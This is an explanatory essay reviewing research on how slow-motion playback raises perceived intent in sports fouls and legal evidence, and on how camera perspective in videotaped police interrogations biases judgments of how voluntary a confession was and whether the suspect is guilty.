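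Under IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27*, officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as where an offence took place, where one player made contact with another, or whether the ball went out of play. They should use normal speed to judge the "intensity" of an offence and whether touching the ball with a hand or arm was an offence. This applies to both the VAR's initial check and the referee's own review.

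The wording is practically the same as in the 2019/20 edition that Mather and Breivik quoted when they argued for a change. FIFA, football's world governing body, lists three adjustments to the VAR protocol for the edition that took effect on 1 July 2026, and none concerns replay speed. The words "in general" make the rule closer to firm guidance than to a ban, and a referee can ask for other speeds during a review.

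According to KU Leuven's press release, IFAB based its guidelines on the finding that slow motion made referees harsher. Spitz and colleagues recommend using only real-time footage to judge the danger, impact or intent of a tackle. They doubt that reminding officials that the footage is slowed would be enough, because people who know about such an influence often fail to correct for it fully. They also object to treating slow replays as the objective standard for a referee who had to decide in real time.

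Schneider and Zhou called for much the same division after the 2026 World Cup. They would let referees use slow motion to confirm contact but not to judge how hard it was. They cite the study of 88 referees and worry that a clear image of an isolated moment can be mistaken for a complete account of what happened.

Mather and Breivik think IFAB could relax the rule. The officials in their study showed no consistent bias, and if slow motion helps officials distinguish yellow-card from red-card offences, the rule deprives them of useful information when it matters most. A referee who suspects that a player used excessive force might see in slow motion that the boot only brushed the opponent's shin.

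Present evidence somewhat favors keeping the rule. Neither study found that slow motion made officials agree significantly more with senior colleagues about cards, so forbidding it for those decisions probably reduces accuracy very little. Allowing it might double the rate of red cards for yellow-card tackles. In the English study, officials who saw the slow clip first judged contact to be heavier, which also supports the rule because the force of contact is one of the things IFAB wants officials to judge at normal speed.

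How much this changes real matches is uncertain. Officials in the experiments judged each incident from scratch, whereas a review during a match can overturn the referee's original decision only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident. This standard should filter out some of the borderline cases in which slow motion has the most influence, unless slow motion also makes the original decision look more obviously wrong.

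Mather and Breivik go too far when they also apply their findings to criminal cases. They acknowledge elsewhere that their conclusions hold only for elite officials and leave open whether supporters and television pundits are immune to the effect. Jurors have even less practice than pundits at judging the kind of act they see on screen.

Handball is the offence that depends most directly on intent, but it has the least evidence. A player commits it by deliberately touching the ball with a hand or arm, or by touching it after making his body "unnaturally bigger". Bauch and colleagues knew of no earlier peer-reviewed study of how people interpret such incidents. Their study included slow-motion replays but did not compare playback speeds.

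Their results do suggest why referees might resist a slow-motion bias that affects others. When explaining their handball decisions, referees mostly considered whether the arm was in a natural position, while coaches and players put more weight on whether the player could have avoided the ball. As with the American football tackle, a sense that the player had more time should mainly affect judgments about whether he could have avoided the ball, which count for less in referees' decisions.

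## Why might playback speed change perceived intent?

The main explanation for the slow-motion intentionality bias is that viewers feel the actor had more time and infer that he used it to plan. They may overestimate how many seconds passed, or they may know the correct duration but feel that it was ample time. The test with a displayed clock that Chicago Booth describes suggested the second possibility, and later experiments have measured viewers' duration estimates separately from their sense of how much time the actor had.

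### Getting the duration wrong

A viewer who wants to know how long a slowed-down act really took needs to know how long the clip lasts and how fast it is playing:

original duration = clip duration × speed factor

A two-second act shown at 0.25x lasts eight seconds on screen. A viewer who knows the playback speed can multiply 8 by 0.25 to get the correct two seconds. A viewer who believes the speed is 0.5x will infer four seconds, twice as much time as the person really had, and one who doesn't notice the slow motion will infer eight.

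The formula can also be used to estimate what playback speed a viewer may have assumed when she misjudged an action's original duration. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) gives the example of a four-second basketball throw that lasts 16 seconds in slow motion. If a viewer guessed that the throw originally took six seconds, she would be treating the clip as if it ran at 6/16, or 0.375x, when it ran at 0.25x.

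The same three researchers had already tested whether people make this mistake. In *Why Do Actions in Slow Motion Appear to Last Longer?* (Sperl, Hüttner and Schroeger, 2021), 239 people watched sports actions at original speed or in slow motion and estimated how long each had really taken. They gave longer estimates for slower clips. When the researchers stated the playback speed, the overestimation disappeared. *The impact of video speed on the estimation of time duration* (Schütz, Schweizer and Plessner, 2021) also found, in three experiments with 309 participants, that people overestimated durations in slow motion.

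If slow motion raises viewers' ratings of intent because they overestimate how much time the actor had, then telling them the playback speed should remove this effect.

### Labelling the speed

Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger tested this prediction in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection. They took four fouls from one American college basketball game, lasting 2.6 to 8 seconds, and prepared each at normal speed, 0.5x and 0.25x. Participants watched each of the 12 clips twice, then rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the foul was and how much time the player had to plan it. One group saw the playback speed labelled in the corner of the picture, while the other saw the same clips without the label.

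In a second round, none of the participants received labels. Half estimated the original duration in seconds, and the other half estimated how much each clip had been slowed down.

The 40 participants in the main sample gave significantly higher intent ratings to the 0.25x clips than to the normal-speed or 0.5x clips, but rated normal speed and 0.5x about the same. The label did not significantly change their overall intent ratings or how much those ratings rose with slow motion.

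Hüttner and colleagues had based the sample size on their 2021 results for duration, but the effect on intent was smaller. They therefore ran further analyses on all 102 people with usable data, 56 of whom had seen the label. In this larger sample, the label lowered intent ratings overall (p = 0.025). But the ratings still rose with slow motion, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was smaller in the labelled group (p = 0.82). Ratings of planning time also rose with slow motion, whether or not people saw the label.

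The overall drop in ratings doesn't show that the label partly corrects the slow-motion bias. The drop appeared only in the exploratory analysis, and the label seems to have lowered ratings by a similar amount at every speed. That includes clips labelled as original speed, whose ratings shouldn't change if the label corrects for slow motion. The label may have made people more cautious about accusing a player of anything.

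The study was also too small to show that labels have no effect on the bias. In the larger sample, slowing a clip from normal speed to 0.25x raised intent ratings by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (measured on the changes in each person's ratings). With groups of 46 and 56, the margin of error for a difference between the groups' increases is about 0.39. If the label had halved the increase, the groups would have differed by about 0.19, which the study could easily have missed. If the label had removed the increase, the difference would have been about 0.62, which the study would probably have detected.

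Other features of the design could have made the results less clear. Everyone saw every foul at all three speeds, so even participants without labels could compare the versions. Participants also missed about 16% of the fouls, more often at normal speed than in slow motion, and could skip the ratings for those they missed. The averages for different speeds may therefore cover slightly different sets of fouls.

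The published statistics also appear to contain some misprints. For the label's effect on planning-time ratings in the larger sample, the paper gives an F value of 18.56, which would be very strong evidence of an effect. But the p-value beside it is 0.127, and the reported effect size implies an F of about 2. The F value is most likely the error, because the paper's text also reports no significant effect.

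### Seconds and the feeling of time

The experiments suggest that the bias does not come entirely from misjudging how many seconds passed. Telling viewers the playback speed removed their error about seconds in 2021, but a clear effect on intent remained in the registered report. In the larger sample, people rated the fouls as more intentional when they felt that the players had more time to plan (r = 0.57), but not when they gave longer estimates in seconds (r = −0.15, not significant).

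This argument combines two studies because the registered report did not clearly reproduce the label's correction of duration estimates. In its larger sample, the label seemed to reduce the overestimation, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.08). Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, call this a replication, which is too generous. However, the test was hard because participants made these estimates in the second round, when the labels were no longer shown.

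The correlation of 0.57 doesn't prove that the feeling of time causes the judgment of intent. Participants answered both questions together, and some people may give high ratings to everything. The inference could also run the other way, since someone who has decided that a foul was deliberate may conclude that the player had time to plan it.

The same group has since described a further series of experiments in a conference abstract, *The pitfalls of slow motion replay* (Sperl, Hüttner and colleagues). People rated sports fouls for duration, intent and planning time, and information about playback speed reduced the biases in these ratings "to different extents". That sounds more hopeful than the registered report, but the abstract gives no figures, and the series may include the registered experiment. No journal article on the whole series is known as of October 2026.

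### Do viewers do the calculation?

The formula shows what a viewer should infer from her beliefs about a clip, but people may not make this inference. Steinhof and colleagues tested this by measuring all three quantities in the formula, though they did not measure judgments of intent. Their 177 participants watched a woman shake dice, pour tea and light candles. The clips ran at normal speed, in slow motion at 0.43x or as a time lapse at 2.3x. After each clip, participants learned whether to estimate its playback speed, its length on screen or the length of the original event.

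Participants thought the altered speeds were closer to normal than they were, so the slow clips seemed less slow and the time lapses less fast. They also misjudged both durations. The table shows their average estimates in seconds as a percentage of the true value:

| Playback speed | Estimated clip duration | Estimated original duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43x | 61% | 134% |
| Normal | 74% | 83% |
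| 2.3x | 103% | 78% |

In slow motion, viewers' errors about playback speed and clip duration should tend to cancel out when they estimate how long the event really took. Suppose an eight-second clip runs at 0.25x, so the event took 8 × 0.25 = 2 seconds. A viewer who thinks the clip lasted five seconds and ran at 0.4x would still get the correct duration, because 5 × 0.4 is also 2.

The participants' errors in estimating speed and clip duration canceled out on average. When Steinhof and colleagues multiplied each person's two estimates, the results averaged within about a tenth of a second of the true duration. But for slow motion, the durations that participants gave in seconds were about two seconds longer than the calculated ones. At normal speed and in time lapse, the two were within about a third of a second of each other.

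So viewers of slow motion do not seem to multiply their own estimates, even unconsciously. The researchers suggest that viewers may overcompensate in some way. People who thought a slow clip was playing faster did give slightly longer original durations, as the formula predicts, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

This could explain why a speed label corrects estimates in seconds more easily than ratings of intent. A viewer who sees "0.25x" can divide the clip's length by four to get a sensible estimate, but this may not change her impression that the player took his time. In the 2025 conference abstract *From slow motion to time lapse*, Sperl still attributes the distortion to a mistaken "mental backwards calculation" and says that it typically influences perceived intent. But the slow-motion results she published with Steinhof that year fit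 that description poorly.

When people estimated the original duration in seconds, they underestimated it about as much for time-lapse video at 2.3x as for video at normal speed. If the duration people perceive in seconds determines how deliberate an act looks, speeding up a clip should hardly change that impression, even though slowing it down does.

*Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments* (Ribatti, Lanciano and colleagues, 2024) tested much smaller speed changes, both slower and faster. In the study, 300 people watched a 45-second video of an assault on a bus at one of five speeds, from 0.88x to 1.12x. Speed had no significant overall effect on ratings of criminal intent. This is weak evidence against the time account, because a viewer who didn't notice the slowing at 0.88x would overestimate the duration by only about 14% (1/0.88 =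 1.14).

### More detail, or a different focus

Slow motion may also draw viewers' attention to different parts of the picture, as Spitz and colleagues suggest. They cite eye-movement research in which people first look around a scene and then examine particular parts of it. A slow clip leaves more time for close examination, so a viewer might dwell on a raised boot that she would otherwise barely see. If this explains the bias, eye movements should differ between speeds, and the bias should shrink when the clips last equally long. The study of English officials used clips of equal length and found no overall bias, which fits the second prediction, although the slow clips also showed less of the action.

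Slow motion is unlikely to affect perceived intent only by revealing hidden detail. Three of the four experiments in *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) used animated stick figures committing sports fouls or attacking someone with an axe or a gun. The scenes lasted between half a second and two seconds. Stick figures have no facial expressions or subtle hand movements for slow motion to reveal, yet intent ratings rose as the animations became slower. Ratings also rose with slower playback in the fourth experiment, which used real sports videos.

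However, those animations had no true recorded speed. If the same stick figure swings an axe over two seconds instead of half a second, a viewer may reasonably see a slower attack and judge it more deliberate. In slowed real footage, the slowness comes from the playback, so it isn't evidence about the attacker.

Anger at the person on screen is unlikely to explain everything either, because slow motion also affects perceived intent when the person has done nothing wrong. In *The effect of slow motion video on consumer inference*, Yin, Jia and Zheng (2021) found that slow motion made people using a product in adverts seem to act more intentionally. Viewers then thought that these people had ulterior motives and found the product less appealing. The effect was weaker among viewers who were generally less inclined to see behaviour as intentional.

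### Getting used to slow motion

George Mather, who ran the study of English officials with Breivik, has proposed that viewers adapt to slow motion. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 2017, people watched a slow-motion or time-lapse video for 30 seconds. Steinhof and colleagues report that after slow motion, the next clip looked too fast. The same shift in perceived speed would make another slow clip look closer to normal.

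In *Too Fast, Too Slow*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Mather suggests that this adaptation could make an act seem more deliberate, because the act takes longer on screen but "it looks like it's at relatively normal speed". In the formula, adaptation moves the believed speed factor towards 1, so the inferred duration moves towards the full length of the clip.

On this account, the bias should grow as people watch more slow motion and fade after they watch normal footage. The football studies give the account little support. Spitz and colleagues alternated slow and real-time clips throughout their experiment, so referees had little chance to stay adapted to slow motion, but it still led to harsher cards. In the English study, officials who watched an incident twice in slow motion should have adapted more than those who watched it twice in real time, but Mather and Breivik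 found no overall increase in the officials' judgments of intent.

However, adaptation may happen too quickly for alternating clips to prevent it. *Relative Time Compression for Slow-Motion Stimuli through Rapid Recalibration* (Kashiwakura and Motoyoshi, 2017) found that observers judged natural films played at 0.25x speed to be shorter than still images. The effect disappeared without repeated exposure to moving clips, which suggests that recent movement quickly changes people's sense of duration. A viewer's standard for normal movement might therefore start to shift during a single slow clip.

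Researchers could test this directly by showing people unrelated footage, at slow or normal speed, before they judge the same incident. If adaptation causes the bias, people who have just watched slow footage should see more intent in a slow clip. No published experiment of this kind is known.

### Weaker links between cause and effect

Spitz and colleagues offer another explanation, based on work by the psychologist Albert Michotte. In his demonstrations, one object moves up to another, which then starts to move. At the right speed, observers see the first object launch the second. When both move much more slowly, they see the objects moving independently.

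In the same way, slow motion might make a tackle look less like the cause of the fall. People judge an event to be shorter when they see one part of it causing another, so weakening that link may make the event seem longer. Viewers may then feel that the player had more time and attribute more premeditation to him. Spitz and colleagues did not test these steps, and the last one is the same as in the main account.

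The explanation predicts that slow motion should matter most when one body visibly moves another, as in a collision, and less when a person acts alone, such as by pointing a gun. Time overestimation, at least, does not require a collision between people, since the 2025 study found it in clips of one woman at a table.

Spitz and colleagues also suggest separately slowing the parts of a clip before and after contact. If viewers see more intent because the player seems to have had time to plan, slowing the approach should affect judgments of intent, but slowing the fall should not. If a weakened causal link is responsible, slowing the fall could also affect them.

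On this account, a viewer who no longer sees the tackle causing the fall might hold the tackler less responsible. But referees in the experiment gave harsher cards in slow motion, so the extra time the tackler appears to have would need to outweigh any loss of responsibility.

### Movement at human speed

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale bias in the attribution of mind*, found that people use speed to judge whether something has a mind. Participants attributed more mental qualities, such as intention and thought, to people, animals and objects when they moved at roughly human speed than when they moved much faster or slower.

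This seems to predict the opposite of the slow-motion intentionality bias. Normal-speed video already shows a person moving at human speed, so slowing it down should make him seem less like someone with intentions. The findings are compatible if some acts are too quick to look deliberate at normal speed. A violent tackle may look like two bodies colliding, and moderate slow motion may bring it closer to the usual pace of deliberate action.

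Perceived intent should then rise as a clip slows down, peak and fall again. Hüttner and colleagues warn that people in extremely slow footage may stop looking human, so viewers no longer see them as intentional agents. The peak should also come sooner for an act that was already slow, so slowing a tackle and a stroll by the same factor would affect perceived intent differently.

So far, the experiments have shown only that intent ratings rise as playback slows. In the basketball study, ratings were highest at 0.25x, the slowest speed tested, and in the 2026 experiments they rose in a roughly straight line as clips slowed down. Neither result rules out a fall at even slower speeds.

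### The Rodney King footage

Slow motion can also help the defense. In March 1991, a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped after a chase. Four officers stood trial the following year, and their lawyers used slowed and frozen footage to defend them. The jury acquitted the officers on every charge except one, on which it could not agree.

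The anthropologist Charles Goodwin analysed the testimony in *Professional Vision* (1994). A police expert for the defence took the jury through the tape in small pieces, dividing the beating into separate uses of force with pauses in which the officers assessed whether King was still a threat. He also pointed to small movements of King's body as signs of aggression. The beating looked continuous and frenzied at full speed, but the expert presented it as a series of measured responses.

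The King case shows that slow motion does not always make violence look worse, but not that it made the officers' acts look less intentional. The defence wanted the jury to see the blows as deliberate, because trained officers are supposed to use force deliberately. If slow motion made the officers seem to have more time to assess King, jurors could have seen more intent and assigned less blame.

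The expert also changed the focal actor by directing attention to King's movements, which invited jurors to ask what King meant to do. If slow motion made those movements look more deliberate, the bias would have favoured the officers. A leg that jerks when a baton hits it might look like the start of an attempt to get up. Freezing the tape between the blow and the jerk could strengthen this impression, much as Michotte's observers saw independent movement when he slowed his objects down.

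Nobody can tell from the trial how much of this came from the slowed playback and how much from the expert's commentary, because no comparable jury saw the slowed tape without the commentary. At a federal trial in 1993, prosecutors called their own police expert to interpret the tape, and a different jury convicted two of the four officers.

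## How does the camera angle change judgments of a filmed confession?

The police expert in the King trial used words to direct jurors' attention to King's movements. A camera's position can also direct attention, which psychologists have studied mostly with filmed police interrogations. A suspect may confess by choice, under pressure from the interrogator, or through some mixture of the two. Viewers tend to judge the same confession more voluntary when the video shows mainly the suspect. G. Daniel Lassiter, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his collaborators ran most of the experiments on this camera perspective bias.

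### Facing one speaker or the other

The idea came from research on ordinary conversation. In 1975, Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers in different places around two people who were talking. The observers rated whichever speaker they were facing as having more influence on the conversation. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, call this the first systematic demonstration of illusory causation in a social setting. Illusory causation means crediting someone or something with unwarranted causal influence because it is more noticeable than the alternatives. In this study, one speaker was more noticeable than the other only because of where the observer sat.

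Two years earlier, Michael Storms had found that a change of viewpoint can also reduce the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. Lassiter, Geers and colleagues report in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* that Storms's observers made less of this error after they watched a videotape of what the other person had been looking at. For example, someone who sees only a fidgeting man may decide that he is nervous by nature, but seeing the angry face opposite him suggests another explanation.

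When Lassiter's group published most of this work, police in the United States and many other countries usually filmed the suspect from behind the interrogator. If people judge interrogations as they judge conversations, this angle should make the suspect seem more responsible for the confession and the interrogator less responsible.

### Three cameras on one confession

*Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter and Irvine, 1986) tested the effect of camera angle with a staged interrogation. A male detective accuses a woman of stealing clothing from a shopping centre, and she denies it at first, then confesses. Three cameras filmed the scene at once. The suspect-focus camera showed the woman from the waist up, with part of the detective's head and one shoulder in the foreground. The interrogator-focus camera did the reverse, and the equal-focus camera showed both people from the side.

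Twenty-four students at the University of Virginia each watched one of the three recordings and rated how much the detective had coerced the suspect, on a scale from 1 to 9. *Videotaped Confessions*, a later review by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2001), reports average ratings of 3.13 for the suspect-focus recording, 4.75 for equal-focus and 6.75 for interrogator-focus.

These averages are rough because each group had only eight people, but the averages for the two extreme camera positions differ by almost half the scale. Students were about equally confident in their answers whichever recording they had watched. This suggests that they weren't merely reluctant to call a confession voluntary when they couldn't see the suspect's face, since such reluctance should have made them less confident.

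When the students saw mainly the woman, they also attributed her behaviour, such as how nervous and talkative she was, more to her personality. This supports illusory causation better than the coercion ratings alone would, because it suggests that the camera position changed what viewers saw as the cause. Perceived intent is a separate question, since the woman meant to confess in every version.

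### Sound recordings, transcripts and longer confessions

The three recordings alone could not show whether suspect-focus made the confession look too voluntary or the other views made it look too coerced. Lassiter and Irvine also had people read a transcript. The readers' ratings were closest to those of the interrogator-focus group, which suggests that suspect-focus misled viewers. Later experiments compared the recordings with both transcripts and audio, the forms in which courts had traditionally received confessions. They also used different crimes (rape, drug trafficking and burglary) and a male suspect.

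In another set of experiments, Lassiter's group had actors perform about half an hour of a real interrogation. The suspect, Bradley Page, was a college student later convicted of the manslaughter of his girlfriend, Bibi Lee, largely because of what he told the police. Elliot Aronson, a psychologist who testified for the defence, described the interrogation from audiotapes. The detectives kept asking Page how he could have left Lee alone in a park. They told him, falsely, that someone had seen him near her grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. When he asked whether a person could "blank it out", they encouraged him to imagine how he might have killed her. He did, but took it back two hours later when he learned that the police considered it a confession.

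The table shows average voluntariness scores from four of these experiments. Each score is the sum of three ratings and can range from 3 (coerced) to 27 (voluntary).

| Confession | People | Suspect-focus | Equal-focus | Interrogator-focus | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape, drugs or burglary | 172 | 17.32 | 14.27 | – | 14.75 | 15.42 |
| Rape or burglary, after group discussion | 362 | 20.97 | 19.65 | 18.48 | 19.31 | 19.30 |
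| Page | 86 | 20.32 | 18.14 | 16.29 | – | – |
| Page | 138 | 19.01 | 17.14 | – | – | – |

Videos focused on the suspect produced the highest score every time, while scores for videos that showed the suspect and interrogator equally were close to those for audio and transcripts. Lassiter's group concludes that the bias comes from pointing the camera at the suspect, not from filming itself. Jones (2018) summarizes the findings the same way before discussing police body cameras.

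However, the transcript is a less stable baseline than it appears in the table. People who read it gave judgments similar to those of equal-focus viewers in these experiments, but similar to those of interrogator-focus viewers in 1986. By the 1986 baseline, even the equal-focus video made the confession look too voluntary. A transcript also leaves out a raised voice or a frightened face, so viewers whose judgments differ from readers' might be using real information.

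The effect is also smaller than the first experiment suggested. In the last row of the table, the two groups' averages differ by 0.35 standard deviations. If you picked one viewer at random from each group, the one who saw mainly the suspect would give the higher score about 60% of the time.

### From voluntariness to guilt

A juror may think the police forced a confession and still believe it, so a change in how voluntary the confession seems need not change the verdict. In the experiment with 172 students, those who saw mainly the suspect found the confession more voluntary but did not think him significantly more likely to be guilty.

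Camera position affected ratings of guilt in the group-discussion experiment. On a nine-point scale, the averages were 8.22 for suspect-focus, 8.13 for equal-focus and 7.55 for interrogator-focus. Almost all of the difference came from the interrogator-focus recording, which police rarely made. Suspect-focus, the usual camera position, raised ratings by less than a tenth of a point compared with equal-focus.

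In two later experiments, participants gave a verdict. In one, 91 students saw only the Page re-enactment. According to Lassiter and colleagues, 96% of those whose video showed mainly Page found him guilty, compared with 83% of those whose video showed both men equally.

The other experiment put the confession into a three-hour film of Page's trial. A retired judge played the judge, two practising lawyers argued the case, and six witnesses testified. Of the 205 participants, 73 were adults eligible for jury duty and the rest were students. In the suspect-focus group, 31% of participants (33 of 106) gave guilty verdicts, compared with 15% (15 of 99) in the equal-focus group.

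Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, describe this as a doubling of the conviction rate and call its size remarkable. But participants gave individual verdicts without discussion. At those rates, a jury of twelve would start with an average of 3.7 votes for conviction after the suspect-focus recording and 1.8 after the equal-focus one, so most juries would presumably acquit Page either way.

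In the two experiments, the other evidence also seems to have mattered much more than the camera position. About nine in ten people convicted Page when they saw only his confession, but fewer than one in four did after seeing the whole trial. That drop is several times larger than the effect of camera position in either experiment, though the comparison is rough because the samples and procedures differed.

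In a second trial film, camera position affected ratings but not verdicts. The film told the story of Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old from Connecticut who came home in 1973 and found his mother murdered. The police questioned him for 16 hours and persuaded him that he had killed her and repressed the memory. Fifty-two residents of an Ohio town watched the film. Their ratings of voluntariness and guilt were highest when the camera focused on the suspect and lowest when it focused on the interrogator, but their yes-or-no answers did not differ significantly. Lassiter's group had planned a larger sample but stopped early because many participants disliked watching the 40-minute confession twice.

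### Real recordings and professional viewers

Actors may overplay a detective or a suspect, so researchers also needed to test real footage. In *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations* (2009), Lassiter, Ware and colleagues used police recordings of actual suspects. Their first experiment compared judgments of two confessions, which may have differed in more than camera position. For the second, they edited a single equal-focus recording into a suspect-focus version and an interrogator-focus version. The bias still appeared, even though the words and behaviour were the same in both versions.

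The law professor Mnookin reports in *Camera Perspectives Important in Videotaped Interrogations* that one study found camera angle also biases judges and police interrogators. This matters because in the United States a judge often decides whether a confession was voluntary before any juror hears it. The finding also differs from the mixed results on slow motion in football, where some trained officials showed no overall bias. Referees regularly judge tackles from replays and get feedback on those decisions from their seniors, whereas a judge seldom finds out whether a confession she admitted was coerced.

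### Does the suspect look more believable?

The simplest alternative explanation is that viewers find the suspect more truthful when the camera faces him, and conclude from this that he spoke freely. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, tested this by having the 138 students in the last row of the table rate both the credibility and the voluntariness of Page's confession. Suspect-focus raised the voluntariness score but not the credibility score, which was 14.18 for suspect-focus and 14.55 for equal-focus. The two judgments were almost unrelated (r = 0.12).

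Mnookin writes that jurors who see only the suspect are more likely to believe the confession. The experiment designed to test this found no such effect, although the higher guilt ratings in other experiments give her claim some support.

The wording of the credibility questions may explain some of the conflict. Two of the three asked how believable the suspect's statements were and whether he was "completely truthful". Before he imagined killing Lee, Page said he had no memory of leaving home that night. Viewers who believed the confession might give him a lower rating because he must have lied earlier, while those who thought him innocent might do so because the confession was false. The score could then stay the same even if the camera changed what people believed about the crime.

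### While watching or afterwards?

Lassiter's group argues that the bias arises in perception. On this account, a viewer who sees mainly the suspect notices different things in the interrogation from the start, and careful thought afterwards cannot recover what she missed. Early theories of illusory causation attributed the bias to memory instead, because people remember conspicuous things better. Lassiter and colleagues cite their own 2002 study as evidence that the difference arises when people first register the events.

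The strongest evidence that the bias arises in perception comes from three experiments in *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006). Participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim before watching a confession. While they watched, some had to keep picturing the victim and others had to rehearse an eight-digit number. Forming a mental image uses some of the same resources as seeing, whereas rehearsing digits mainly occupies verbal memory. Only the mental image interfered with the bias, as expected if the bias arises in perception.

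The digits help rule out simple distraction if the two tasks were equally demanding, but not every other effect of thinking about a victim. Someone who keeps the victim's face in mind may care less about how the police treated the suspect, whatever the camera shows.

Lezlee Ware, Lassiter and two colleagues tracked viewers' eye movements and reported in 2008 that people looked longer at whichever person the camera favoured, and that this partly explained their judgments of how voluntary the confession was.

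People who tend to think harder seem no less prone to the bias. It was no weaker among students who enjoy demanding mental work in the 1992 experiment, or among those who habitually look for complex explanations of behaviour in the experiment with 91 students. Students who look for such explanations were also more inclined overall to call the confession voluntary. These results are consistent with the camera angle affecting perception, since a person can reason carefully from a skewed impression.

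Kwangbai Park and Jimin Pyo, who work in South Korea, also found the bias, but in 2012 they proposed a different explanation. They suggest that the camera position affects which question viewers consider. In their account, viewers who see the suspect tend to ask whether he confessed freely, and viewers who see the detective tend to ask whether the interrogation was coercive. When Park and Pyo gave people one of these questions and then played them only the audio, judgments differed in a similar way. When they gave viewers the question that went with the opposite camera position, the bias disappeared.

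This is hard to explain by perception alone, because the soundtrack gives nobody a better view of either man. But it doesn't explain why picturing a victim should disrupt the bias and rehearsing digits should not. Both processes may contribute, but their practical consequences differ, because a judge can tell jurors which question to consider much more easily than she can change what they noticed.

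Park and Pyo's work is also valuable because it is independent of Lassiter's group. Landström, Af Hjelmsäter and Granhag (2007) were independent too. In *The camera perspective bias*, they studied the real confession of a masked man and asked whether viewers believed him, so their study is more relevant to credibility than to coercion. Two outside groups is a small number for an effect that Lassiter's group has reported in more than a dozen experiments, many of which used the same Page re-enactment.

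### Telling viewers about the camera

None of the groups in the discussion experiment seems to have mentioned the camera angle, so Lassiter's team tried pointing it out. The team told half of 104 students that the angle could affect their judgments and that they should concentrate on what the two people said and did. In another experiment, about half of 87 students pressed a button whenever they noticed something significant in the interrogation, which was meant to keep their attention on its content.

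The 2001 review counts both attempts as failures, because neither reduced the bias significantly. But the gap between suspect-focus and interrogator-focus shrank by about 40% in both, from 3.56 to 2.15 points with the warning and from 3.75 to 2.17 with the button.

The samples were too small to tell whether this was luck. With about 26 people in each of the four groups and the usual spread of scores, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about four points. That is larger than the gap among people who heard no warning, so even a warning that removed the bias could have appeared to fail. The two experiments show that the bias survives a simple warning, but warnings may still reduce it.

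The accountability experiment was meant to make people more careful. Some of its 63 students believed they would have to explain their judgment of the Page confession to a local judge. They wrote the appointment in their diaries, and some were disappointed to learn there would be no meeting. In explaining their decisions, they cited more pieces of evidence than the other students (4.33 against 2.77 on average) and connected the pieces in more complex ways.

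The extra care made almost no difference to the gap between the camera positions. Among students who expected to meet the judge, 73% called the confession voluntary after watching the suspect-focus version and 41% after the equal-focus version. Among the other students, the figures were 76% and 43%. Lassiter and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias doesn't come from lazy thinking. They are probably right, but with 63 people, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 46 percentage points.

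In the film of Page's trial, the judge instructed some jurors to consider whether the confession was reliable and whether the police had obtained it fairly. He gave others the same instruction and also told them not to let the camera perspective influence them. The instructions came just before the confession or at the end of the trial. None of the versions had a significant effect, and Lassiter and colleagues conclude that instructions did not reduce the bias.

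The groups were again very small. Without any instruction, 9 of 24 suspect-focus jurors and 2 of 18 equal-focus jurors convicted Page. When the judge mentioned the camera before the confession, 5 of 20 and 4 of 20 did. When he mentioned it at the end, 5 of 22 and 0 of 15 did. An early warning may work better than a late one, which would make sense if the bias arises while people watch, but one or two different votes in each group would change this pattern.

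Elek, Ware and Ratcliff (2012), in *Knowing when the camera lies*, had more success. They based their instructions on the theory that people can correct a bias only if they know that it exists, which way it pushes them and how strongly. Viewers given the earlier warnings learned only that the camera might influence them. Someone who knows only that and wants to be fair can't tell whether to lean towards the suspect or away from him.

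In the experiment, 156 mock jurors watched authentic confessions, some true and some false. Jurors who had received the instructions judged the suspects in suspect-focus recordings more leniently, but only when the confession was false. This is the result one would hope for, since instructions that made jurors more lenient in every case would also have helped the guilty. However, the experiment used only a few recordings, and the true and false confessions may have differed in other ways. If the evidence of guilt was stronger in the true confessions, for example, jurors may have been too sure of guilt for the instructions to have as much effect.

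### Where to put the camera

If viewers can't be relied on to correct the bias, the police can avoid it by filming the officer and the suspect equally. When New Zealand's police began to videotape interviews nationally in the early 1990s, they read the 1986 experiment and chose to show both people in profile. One of the officers responsible explained the choice in a 1993 letter to Lassiter, which is good evidence of their reasons but not of how New Zealand films interviews today.

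In 2014, the FBI and other US federal agencies began recording most interviews with suspects in custody. As Mnookin describes it, the policy covered whether to record but not where to put the camera. She supports recording because it discourages coercion and settles disputes about what happened, but worries that jurors will find a vivid confession hard to doubt.

Police have filmed the suspect's face because they expect it to show whether he is lying. The police in New South Wales cited Freud's remark that a man whose lips are silent "chatters with his fingertips". The evidence that demeanor reveals lying is poor. In a 1999 study by Saul Kassin and Christina Fong, people who had watched training videos for police interrogators were worse at telling true statements from false ones than people without the training, but more confident.

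Equal-focus filming doesn't guarantee equal attention, because a person can stand out for reasons other than his size in the picture. Jennifer Ratcliff, Lassiter and others reported in 2010 that when white viewers watched equal-focus recordings with a white detective, they judged confessions more voluntary if the suspect belonged to a racial minority. One possible explanation is that the suspect's race made him stand out. Another is prejudice, which moving the camera won't remove. The profile view that New Zealand chose may therefore leave some of the bias in place, at least for minority suspects.

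### More accurate or only more lenient?

Equal-focus recordings make viewers less inclined to call a confession voluntary, which helps with coerced confessions but could hurt with voluntary ones.

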